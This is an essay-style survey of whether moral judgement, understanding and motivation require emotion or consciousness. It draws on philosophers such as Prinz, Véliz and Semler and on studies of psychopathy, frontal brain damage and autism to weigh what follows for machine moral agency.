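Jesse Prinz makes the strongest claim for emotion, though he doubts that morality needs empathy. According to Prinz, to believe that theft is wrong is to have a lasting disposition to feel anger at other people's thefts and guilt at one's own. People keep this disposition, and so the belief, even when they are asleep. If Prinz is right, a machine with no emotional dispositions of its own makes no moral judgements, however well it can tell a theft from a gift and even if somebody else feels anger at the theft.

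In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) reconstructs an argument that moral judgements must consist of emotions because emotions are both necessary and sufficient for them. This inference is doubtful. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys, and vice versa, hearts would not be kidneys. Eggers concludes that the available evidence is compatible with the rationalist view that moral judgements are beliefs.

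Some of the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people condemn a case of harmless incest between siblings and then struggle to say why. Haidt infers that gut reactions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning mostly defends them afterwards. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replies that there is little evidence that people lack reasons. Sleeping with one's sister risks much later misery, and people may be responding to that risk before they can put it into words. Joshua May adds that emotions with an unrelated cause, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, have only small effects on moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends the sentimentalists on this point, because their main evidence is that we condemn the same sorts of behaviour that make us angry anyway, not that bad smells affect our judgements. According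 to the entry, rationalists have to treat this overlap between condemnation and anger as a coincidence.

This dispute is about how humans reach moral judgements. Evidence that clearly favoured Haidt would make it likely that humans judge mainly by feeling, but it wouldn't show that nothing can judge in another way. Prinz needs the further claim that a state without emotion would not be a moral judgement, which is a claim about what "moral judgement" means or what a moral judgement is.

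### Neo-sentimentalism

People argue about whether anger is deserved, which would be odd if calling something wrong were only a way of being angry. Suppose the neighbour had quietly paid off J.'s overdue rent. Once we found out, our anger might linger, but we would stop thinking that he had acted wrongly. Neo-sentimentalists build their theory on this difference between feeling angry and judging an act wrong. They usually hold that judging an act wrong means judging that certain emotions towards it are fitting, such as guilt in the person who did it and anger in everyone else.

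A person can judge that an act merits guilt or anger without feeling either. I can think a joke is funny on a day when nothing would make me laugh, and someone who never feels jealous can still think a friend's jealousy is uncalled for. But somebody must be capable of guilt and anger, or those emotions wouldn't exist for the act to merit.

How much more the judge needs depends on what "fitting" means. In *Values and Emotions*, Christine Tappolet distinguishes a normative version of the theory, in which an emotion is fitting if one ought to feel it, from a descriptive version, in which it is fitting if it corresponds to the facts about value. Tappolet prefers the descriptive version, which is also more favorable to machines, since a being without emotions might be able to learn those facts some other way.

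Shaun Nichols objects in *Sentimentalism naturalized* that neo-sentimentalist theories are far too complicated to describe ordinary moral judgement. A small child who says that hitting is wrong is hardly assessing whether guilt would be appropriate. Nichols still thinks that emotional responses play a key part in everyday judgement, so his objection does not support rationalism. But it does suggest that neo-sentimentalism is a better account of how a careful adult could justify a moral judgement than of how anyone reaches one.

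### A blind person's colour words

Raffaele Rodogno uses neo-sentimentalism to argue against the idea that machines without emotion can make moral judgements. In Rodogno's view, nobody can use the concept *morally wrong* correctly without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate, and this requires experience of those emotions. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) reports Rodogno's supporting comparison. A blind woman has a device that identifies the frequency of light reflected by whatever she touches. She can say that the tomato is red and the grass green, and she can draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw from this. But she cannot grasp why some colours seem calming or cheerful, because those connections depend on how the colours look. A robot that classifies actions as wrong would similarly fail to grasp why they call for guilt or indignation.

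Semler answers that this sets the standard for having a concept too high. The blind woman misses some inferences about red, but it is implausible that she has no concept of red. She can also learn that blue calms people and how this happens in the brain, and perhaps guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

Research on blindness gives Semler some support. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color* (2021) describes work at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This undermines John Locke's assumption that blind people could never truly understand colour, though judging whether two bananas match is quite different from Rodogno's examples of colour and mood. Blind people also learn about colour in a world full of sighted people. A community where nobody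 had ever seen would not have invented the word "red" for the look of a tomato. A machine's moral concepts could similarly depend on people who have felt guilt, and the machine could still use those concepts.

Rodogno also argues that we need emotions while growing up to acquire the concept of wrongness. This is plausible for children. Semler replies that examples or explicit definitions might teach the concept to another kind of learner.

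### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but experiences nothing. It would give to charity, insult people, apologise and keep promises without ever feeling pleasure, pain or remorse. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being could not be a moral agent. Véliz says the same of algorithms, which she regards as partial zombies because they take over some human decisions and feel nothing. She argues that identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so no agent can fall between Moor's explicit and full ethical agents.

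The argument has one part about understanding and another about motivation. Véliz says that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. When we consider doing something, we imagine its effects on others, and we flinch or take pleasure at the thought because we remember similar feelings of our own. Véliz does not think we need to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been hurt in other ways.

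The part about motivation comes from Hume. A robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but according to Véliz the strain on the person's arms only triggers an instruction and is not a *reason* for the robot. Reasons are considerations that matter to us, and "entities that do not feel cannot value". In another example, a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason the woman gave.

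Some of Véliz's examples concern how inflexible programs were in 2021. Véliz says that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a killer robot could not reflect on the results of its work and become a pacifist. People can now give a language model an objection to a plan and get a different plan, or ask for something harmful and get a refusal with an explanation. A critic can say that nothing really matters to the model when it does this, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that machines lack feeling, and no longer on their inflexibility.

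### Could a robot have everything except experience?

Semler asks readers to imagine that they are helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity they like except phenomenal consciousness. They can give it what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available throughout the system for memory and reasoning, and Semler agrees that a moral agent needs this. Semler goes through the capacities that moral agency seems to require, looking for one that such a robot could not have.

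**Action.** To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't usually feel like anything. Desire is a harder case. Semler describes Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker need not involve any conscious experience, and neither need her more distant aim of sharing what she knows. On a widely held account, a desire is whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it involves feeling. Some philosophers define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it, but if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things.

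However, Thea is a conscious person, and she might not want to share her knowledge if nothing had ever pleased or hurt her. Her example shows that someone can have a particular desire without feeling it. To conclude that a being with no feelings at all could have desires, one must also accept that a desire is nothing more than what it does.

**Moral concepts.** Toddlers act, but they are not yet moral agents, because they lack concepts such as wrongness. Semler suggests that having moral concepts involves at least being able to tell a moral rule from a convention and to apply the concepts in sophisticated ways, as people do. Some of the concepts morality uses, such as equality, have no obvious connection with experience. Other concepts, such as *sandpaper*, are connected with experience, but a person can have them without it. Someone can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched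 it.

Pain seems different, and Semler distinguishes two concepts of it. The first-person concept comes from how pain feels, and the third-person concept is the one we use to think about somebody else's pain. The robot could have only the third-person concept. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them.

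**Responding to moral reasons** involves noticing what matters, seeing that it counts for or against an action, and being able to decide differently because of it. For example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt no one. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quick route, and be ready to take the quick route if the bystander leaves. People often notice suffering because they feel something, but they can also learn of it from a report. Semler denies that an agent must feel the pull of a reason in order to follow it. If we discovered that no feelings had influenced a woman's thoughtful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons for them.

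Semler would therefore describe the zombie on the woman's foot differently, as moving because it believes it is hurting her and wants her not to be hurt. If that belief and desire are real, the zombie has acted for the reason she gave.

**Moral understanding.** Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly and understand none of it. To say what is missing, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to J.'s neighbour, a person who understands why he acted wrongly can:

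- follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that it was wrong from the fact that he took a day's skilled work and gave nothing back;
- draw the matching conclusion about a similar case, such as a student who borrows a friend's notes all year and never lends her own;
- give the right explanation when told only that the neighbour acted wrongly;
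- give the right explanation for the similar case too.

These are abilities to reason and explain, and none of them obviously requires feeling. Language models already show all six in many everyday cases, though Semler makes no claim about existing systems. A reader may therefore suspect that the list leaves something out, but would need an argument to show that it does. A more immediate question is whether the models still show these abilities when a case is unlike anything in their training.

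Semler also points out that people often understand moral matters beyond their own experience. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. A woman who has sometimes been sad should not assume this tells her what depression is like. We can see why it is wrong to torment an octopus even though we have no idea how the octopus feels.

### Moved without feeling

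Véliz could accept most of this and still ask what would move the robot to act. Semler's first answer is that if only feelings could move us, we would do everything for the sake of our own feelings, and most philosophers reject that kind of egoism. This doesn't refute Véliz's argument, which requires only that feelings cause our actions, not that they be the goal. Pity can move me to help you even if I'm not helping to get rid of the pity.

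Semler's claim that desires need not be felt is more convincing. A robot could want other people to be well off, and it might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying desires about itself. Hume's calm passions also support Semler's claim. Although he thought they produce a little feeling, he identified them by what they make us do.

The zombie is also a problem for the theory Véliz uses it to support. By definition it does whatever its human twin does, so if the twin pulls a child out of a pond, the zombie does too, and something in it causes the action. Hume argued that reason can't produce action without help. Whatever provides that help in the zombie is not felt, so if zombies are possible, the argument from motivation can't exclude them. Véliz would have to say that the zombie has an impulse but no values. That is a different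 objection, about whether anything matters to the zombie, and Hume's point about what produces action doesn't settle it.

Véliz rejects talk of "drives" in AI systems for a related reason. She argues that a machine that pursues a goal is only doing what its designers made it do, and that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them. Semler disputes that responding to reasons requires this feeling.

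### Who has to prove what?

Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one is possible is partly speculative. Semler also grants that emotion may be necessary for moral agency in human beings, and that the argument will not persuade those who tie responsibility to emotion. But Semler claims to have shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary must explain why the robot fails to meet one of the conditions or name another that it cannot meet.

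Intuitions about zombies will not meet this burden. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, compares them with the intuitions of someone who believes that fire needs phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. If told that a fireplace contains no phlogiston, this person will feel sure that there can be no fire in it. That feeling comes from the theory, so it is not evidence for the theory. The same problem affects intuitions about Semler's own zombie, which harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Readers who find it responsible probably did not already think that responsibility requires consciousness.

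Gudmunsen also argues, less convincingly, that consciousness is not a condition of moral agency for non-humans, because we cannot know whether they are conscious and so our practice of calling them moral agents or not cannot depend on it. But Gudmunsen accepts that we have good reason to think other people are conscious, and our idea of a moral agent comes from people. Consciousness could be part of that idea even if we never find out which other beings have it.

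Semler is right that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says moral judgment or understanding requires feeling. That is a claim about every possible being, so examples of how humans judge and understand are not enough to support it. But Semler has not proved that a being without feeling could judge or understand morally, since all the people in the examples are conscious. A company that says its care robot understands why a patient's refusal matters also has to provide evidence.

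Semler's argument also concerns only felt states. The robot in the thought experiment has desires, and its engineers could also give it functional emotions. So a sentimentalist could agree with Semler about consciousness and still hold that a moral judge needs something that functions like anger and guilt.

### Is some experience of pain necessary?

Véliz's most defensible claim is the modest one that a moral agent needs *some* experience of pain and pleasure, from which it can work out the rest. Semler's examples do not refute this, because someone who has never been a refugee has certainly been cold or frightened.

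A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared such patients with other people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients knew as much as the comparison group about which situations hurt, and they were about as ready to infer pain from a face. But when they watched videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the pain lower, and their ratings varied more. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but the researchers did not find this pattern in the comparison group.

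So a person can recognise and take seriously a pain that he has never felt, though he is likely to underestimate it when the victim is silent. That is a serious fault in a carer, but training might reduce it. However, *Pain suffering and the self* notes that people with this condition still feel distress when they see pictures of injured bodies, so they are not a test of a being with no feelings at all. They know what it is for something to be unpleasant, and that may be all the acquaintance that Véliz requires.

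Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, gives the best reason for thinking that acquaintance matters. Kahane argues that an agent who feels pain for the first time gains new *normative* knowledge, or knowledge about what there is reason to do. The agent may already have heard that pain is bad, but after feeling it no longer has to take anyone's word for it.

This bears on Semler's inclusion of the knowledge that causing pain is bad in the robot's third-person concept of pain. The robot could have learned this only from beings that feel, or from their writing. If asked why it is wrong to break a man's arm, it can say that this would hurt him, that he wants not to be hurt, and that he will be unable to work. If asked why hurting is bad apart from what people want and what it prevents them from doing, it has to rely on what we tell it. Hills's abilities are a test of understanding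 rather than of belief on trust, and on this one point the robot would seem to have only belief on trust.

A robot that relies on other people's knowledge of suffering may still have some moral understanding. People also rely on others to tell them how bad experiences they have not had are, and they reason well from what they are told. The claim that a judge must have felt pain, or something like it, to understand anything about right and wrong therefore remains unproven, though it is much harder to deny that somebody must have felt it. Such a robot could probably judge most familiar cases well. It would have most trouble with a creature whose suffering nobody had yet described, and people have sometimes judged those cases badly too.

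## What do people with impaired emotion or empathy show?

If a person who felt nothing at all judged and acted well, the necessity claim would be false, but nobody has ever found anyone who feels nothing. The nearest cases are people who seem to feel less than others, or who have lost particular emotions through a brain injury. If moral capacity depends on emotion, it should decline as emotion does, and psychologists have tested this prediction.

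Most of the research is on people with psychopathy or with damage to the front of the brain. Philosophers have also compared autistic people with these groups, on the largely mistaken assumption that autistic people lack empathy.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, callousness, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. Clinicians who work with offenders usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist, scoring each of its twenty items from 0 to 2 using interviews and records. The usual threshold for calling someone psychopathic is 25 or 30 points out of 40.

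In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Even small children usually think that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair told ten psychopathic offenders and ten others stories about breaking each kind of rule, and asked whether each act was wrong, why, and whether it would still be wrong if the people in charge permitted it. The psychopathic offenders largely failed to separate the two kinds of rule, and were less likely than the others to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

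Blair traced this to early childhood. Most children find another person's distress unpleasant and stop what they are doing when they see it. In time the thought of hurting someone becomes unpleasant in itself, and hurting seems wrong even when nobody forbids it. A child who barely reacts to other people's distress would learn only that adults disapprove of certain things. If Blair is right, human beings need emotion to acquire an ability that Semler counts among the minimum requirements for having moral concepts.

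One of Blair's findings doesn't fit the theory well. He expected the psychopathic offenders to treat the rule against hitting as a convention, but they instead treated conventions as moral rules, saying that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. They may have been trying to impress the authorities detaining them.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the temptation to condemn every act. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half broke moral rules and half broke conventions, and had them sort the acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted, but their IQ did.

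In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) objects that this version was too easy because telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group helped them answer. He also reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. A clever prisoner can learn how other people use the word "moral" without seeing the point of it. Levy adds that prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of the checklist, which covers traits such as shallow feeling and lack of remorse, did sort less accurately.

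Levy's objection weakens the study as evidence that psychopathic people understand morality. But if people can do much of the sorting by intelligence, they can learn to draw the distinction without relying on feeling. Perhaps a machine could learn it in the same way, though a sorting task couldn't show whether the machine understood the distinction.

### Would you push the man?

Researchers have more often used sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but refuse to push the man. Psychologists call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian", and many think people refuse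 to push because the idea of killing someone with their own hands horrifies them. If they are right, people who feel less horror should be more willing to push.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They compared six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged in adulthood with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. All six people with ventromedial damage had abnormally weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, according to clinicians' interviews and reports from their families. The six patients' intelligence was generally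 intact.

Everyone read 50 scenarios. The patients answered normally on non-moral problems and on moral problems where the harm was impersonal, as with the switch. When the harm was hands-on, their odds of endorsing it were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The whole difference came from thirteen hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save other people. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, every patient rejected the act, as nearly everyone else did.

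Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the rules they learned before their injuries, including rules against harming people and for saving as many as possible. In the easier cases, there is no strong reason to break the rule against harm, so the patients give the usual answer. In the hard cases, the two rules conflict, and the patients lack the aversion that would lead most people to refuse.

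Brain damage does not always make people more utilitarian. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than the comparison group did, and skin measurements showed more emotional arousal. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that emotion affects how people answer these dilemmas.

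That still falls well short of establishing the necessity claim. Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for *normal* judgements in a particular set of cases, but a normal judgement need not be correct. A utilitarian would say that the patients with frontal damage got the hard cases right more often than anyone else. Whether or not the utilitarian is right, the patients did make moral judgements, and most of those judgements were the same as everybody else's.

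Patients with the same kind of damage refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both these refusals and the results of the dilemma studies. It also points out that the game involves real money, while participants in dilemma studies don't actually have to push anyone. Koenigs and colleagues think the injury dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when someone treats them badly.

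These patients also seem to judge an action mainly by its outcome rather than the intention behind it, according to a 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. They may therefore be lenient towards a would-be poisoner whose victim survives. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more lenient than other prisoners about accidental harm, perhaps because they feel so little for the victim.

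### How much does psychopathy change moral judgement?

If weak emotion made the frontal patients more utilitarian, it should do the same to psychopathic people. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas of the same kind to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than hands-on harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Yet the psychopathic men did seem less emotional, since their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly in a separate stress test, while the other groups' levels did. Cima and colleagues conclude that these judgements do not require normal social emotions.

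Fourteen men are too few to conclude confidently that there is no difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where hands-on harm would help other people, the psychopathic men were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to cause it. A larger study might have shown that this difference was not due to chance.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) gives a better estimate by combining 23 studies with 4,376 participants. It found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, so psychopathy accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be an overestimate, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The analysis also counts utilitarian answers to dilemmas as a sign of moral deficit, which many philosophers would dispute. On tests that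 instead score the reasons people give, from self-interest at the bottom to universal principles at the top, the correlation was 0.10, which could be due to chance.

One of the samples consisted of 191 students (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*). Those with more selfish and manipulative traits tended to give less principled reasons (a correlation of −0.29). Students who scored high on coldheartedness, the trait closest to a lack of feeling, reasoned about as well as the rest and were no more utilitarian. This is only one sample of students, and probably few of them were very cold. But it raises the possibility that selfishness impairs moral reasoning more than weak emotion does.

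All this research also assumes that psychopathic people lack empathy, an assumption that has recently come into doubt. *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies that tested the empathy of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. Of 1,672 reported results, 89% showed no significant effect, and the share was even higher in the studies best able to detect one. Counting results is a crude method. Many of the studies also relied on questionnaires of doubtful validity, and people who lie easily may not describe their own empathy truthfully. Other researchers still think that psychopathy reduces affective empathy in particular. But if Larsen and colleagues are right, psychopathic people have empathy, so their normal moral judgement is not evidence about whether such judgement requires it.

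### Knowing and caring

Cima and colleagues think that psychopathic people differ from others in what they care about rather than in what they know. Their study does not test this directly, because they asked participants what they would do ("Would you push the man?"), and someone can answer yes while believing that pushing him would be wrong.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked 102 students whether the act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional traits, were more willing to do the harmful act but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is the gap between judgement and motivation that Cima and colleagues describe, although it appeared in students and only in what they said they would do. A later study of criminal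 offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), found no meaningful link between the total psychopathy score and moral decisions, because different parts of the score were linked to different decisions.

Some evidence suggests that moral knowledge is impaired too. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy have different standards and also misjudge other people's. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When they asked instead about causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect the answers. So psychopathic people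 may know most of what others know about right and wrong but still be poor judges of how bad it is to frighten someone.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot showed a failure of motivation without any sign of malice. Surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but his memory, vocabulary and mathematical ability survived. Edge's *Caring Machines* recounts that he struggled to decide what to have for lunch, when to see the doctor and which colour of pen to write with. Damasio found that Elliot could think of many sensible ways to deal with a social problem and did well on a test of moral reasoning, but Elliot remarked afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio explained this by proposing that signals from the body normally mark some options as good or bad before we have thought them through.

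Elliot had as much trouble with trivial choices, such as which pen to use, as with keeping promises. This suggests that emotion helps people make decisions of all kinds, and that when it is impaired, their moral conduct suffers along with the rest of their behavior. A psychopathic swindler decides quickly and pursues what he wants, but gives little weight to other people's interests. Both men fail to act on their moral knowledge, but the two failures need different explanations.

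### Learning right from wrong

Elliot and the patients Koenigs and colleagues studied were adults when their brains were damaged. They may have learned what they knew about morality from the guilt, sympathy and scoldings of their childhoods.

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable families. They lied, stole and neglected their responsibilities, and neither punishment nor treatment made much difference. Their behaviour resembled that of people who suffer the damage later, but was more severe. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems and seem never to have learned the rules he still knew. *The neurobiology of moral sense* also describes severe antisocial behaviour, indifference to future consequences and repeated failures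 to correct the behaviour after early damage.

Research on young offenders gives slight support to the idea that emotion matters most while people are learning. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The adults may have caught up by slower means, or they may just have learned what to say.

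Two patients are a small sample, and their injuries did more than weaken moral emotion. Children with this damage seem to learn little from any kind of reward or punishment, so it is hard to tell whether they needed guilt and sympathy to learn morality or only a way to learn from their mistakes. This difference matters for machines because engineers can already build systems that learn from feedback.

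### Autism and conscience

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that morality does not depend on empathy. Kennett reasoned that autistic people, like psychopathic people, have difficulty with empathy. Yet many autistic people care about fairness, worry about whether they have treated others properly, and try hard to work out what they ought to do. So a lack of empathy cannot explain psychopathic people's moral failings. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs a concern to do what there is reason to do, much as Kant thought, and that psychopathic people lack this concern.

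Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had conflated cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel, with affective empathy, which is feeling for them. Psychopathic people often have good cognitive empathy but are not moved by what others feel. Autistic people may have trouble with cognitive empathy, but they do feel for others. The comparison therefore favours the sentimentalists, because autistic people, the group that acts conscientiously, have intact affective empathy.

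Current research mostly supports Aaltola's view of autism. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* calls it a harmful myth that autistic people lack empathy. Their affective empathy is often intact and sometimes stronger than other people's, though they may show it in ways that others don't expect and the usual tests miss. Even the difficulty with cognitive empathy is partly mutual. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued since 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, and that researchers have blamed only autistic people for the misunderstanding.

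Part of the confusion comes from alexithymia. People with this trait have emotions but find it difficult to identify and describe them. About half of autistic people have it, compared with roughly one in twenty of everyone else, and it probably explains some of the emotional differences that earlier researchers attributed to autism. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) found that people with more of the trait feel less concern for others and are readier to sacrifice one person to save several. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* (2022) found that alexithymia helped to explain why undergraduates with the more impulsive and anxious form of psychopathy cared less about avoiding harm.

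So autistic people are not an example of morality without empathy, and Kennett's argument fails as it stands. But Aaltola's conclusion also requires that feeling for others is what makes autistic people conscientious, and one study suggests that this may not be the whole explanation. In 2015, Rebecca Brewer and colleagues asked people how acceptable it would be to say things that would upset someone. Non-autistic people with alexithymia judged differently from those without it, but alexithymia made no such difference among autistic people, who did not seem to base their judgements on the emotions involved. Some autistic people may rely more on principle, which is roughly what Kennett thought.

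The other half of Aaltola's comparison, that psychopathic people lack affective empathy, is also less secure than it was, because Larsen and colleagues found little evidence for it. In 2008 the philosopher Victoria McGeer suggested that the conscientiousness of some autistic people may come from a strong need for order. That would make it independent of empathy but not of emotion, since a need for order is something people feel. Even if Kennett's argument had succeeded, it would not have shown that a being with no emotions could be conscientious.

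### From human brains to machines

Moral judgement seems to depend on emotion less than moral motivation does, and moral learning in early childhood perhaps depends on it most, though the evidence about learning comes from very few people. People who feel less emotion, or whose injuries have dulled their social emotions, still give ordinary answers to most moral questions. Where their answers differ from other people's, they are not always clearly wrong.

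None of this shows what would happen with no emotion at all. Moral judgement might need only a little emotion but still need some, just as a sailor needs very little vitamin C to avoid scurvy but cannot do without it. Even the most severely affected patients in these studies could get angry or frustrated. They had also lived among people who responded to them with affection and resentment, and most had once felt guilt.

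It is equally risky to argue from what these people lost. Elliot's case shows that a human brain stops deciding well when it loses a part it relied on, but not that a system built differently needs such a part. *Caring Machines* reasons from his case that making any decision requires wanting one outcome more than another, that wanting is a feeling, and that a machine without feelings would therefore remain passive when faced with a choice. It concludes that we would have nothing to fear from such a machine, however well it could think. Yet a chess program chooses between two equally good moves without trouble, and AI agents now choose between plans and act on them for hours at a time. One can insist that they do not really *decide* because they feel no wish for either outcome, but that is a claim about what deciding is, and Elliot's brain scan is not evidence for it.

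The findings about childhood may not carry over either. If Blair is right, children learn that hurting is wrong partly because seeing someone cry distresses them. A language model learns from an enormous record of what people have said about hurting and being hurt, and then from training that rewards some answers over others. It may learn the difference between a moral rule and a convention in this way, as the more intelligent prisoners perhaps did. But the two patients with early damage show that a stable home and normal intelligence are not always enough for moral development, at least in human beings.

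The gap between judgement and conduct is more relevant to machines. Elliot did well on a test of moral reasoning but could not run his own life, and the students with psychopathic traits called an act unacceptable but said they would do it. In human beings, good answers to moral questions are therefore poor evidence of good behaviour. Machines may not have this gap, but nobody should assume that they don't. If a care robot correctly explains when to override a patient's refusal of medicine, its makers still have to find out what it does when a patient refuses.

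## Do emotions make moral decisions better or worse?

Almost everyone in those studies could still make moral judgements, though some ran their own lives badly and others treated people badly. This fits the improvement claim, which holds that moral decisions are possible without emotion but better with it. The claim also covers people whose emotions are normal, and for them the evidence is mixed. A nurse's fondness for one patient may save his life, but it may also mean that the woman in the next bed gets an hour less attention.

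### What emotion can contribute

Emotion could improve a moral decision in at least five ways. It directs attention, so that a nurse who is fond of a patient notices when he stops joking. It prompts quick action, as when fright sends her across the ward before she has worked out what is wrong. It keeps people going, as when worry makes her ring the doctor again after three unanswered calls. It helps people learn from mistakes, since guilt over one wrong dose can make her check every label for the rest of her career. Her emotions also show other people what they can expect of her.

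In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained how this last contribution might work. People want partners who will keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. Someone who would feel wretched about cheating is such a partner, but this helps him only if others can recognise it. Blushes, tears and a shaking voice are hard to fake, so others can treat them as evidence of what he feels. A patient who sees that the nurse is upset on his behalf has some reason to think she will keep trying when nobody is checking.

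All five can also do harm. Fondness for one patient draws attention away from the rest, and fright leaves no time to check. Anger keeps people going just as worry does, even when they are doing harm. A doctor who once lost a patient to a rare reaction may withhold a good drug for years. People can also be as visibly loyal to a gang as to a patient.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation of Elliot's troubles is the best-known theory of how emotion improves decisions. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" comes from the Greek for "body"), when a person reconsiders a choice that once turned out badly, the body reacts slightly, perhaps by sweating, and the brain treats the reaction as a warning. This rules out bad options early, so the person only has to reason about the rest. Damasio allowed that the brain can also imitate the bodily reaction instead of waiting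 for it.

Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the rules. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay about $100 a card and decks C and D about $50, but some cards also carry penalties. Overall, players lose $250 for every ten cards they draw from A or B and gain $250 for every ten from C or D.

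Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D, and in the original experiments they began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept drawing from the bad decks. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that these patients reacted to wins and losses after they happened but did not develop the warning reaction beforehand.

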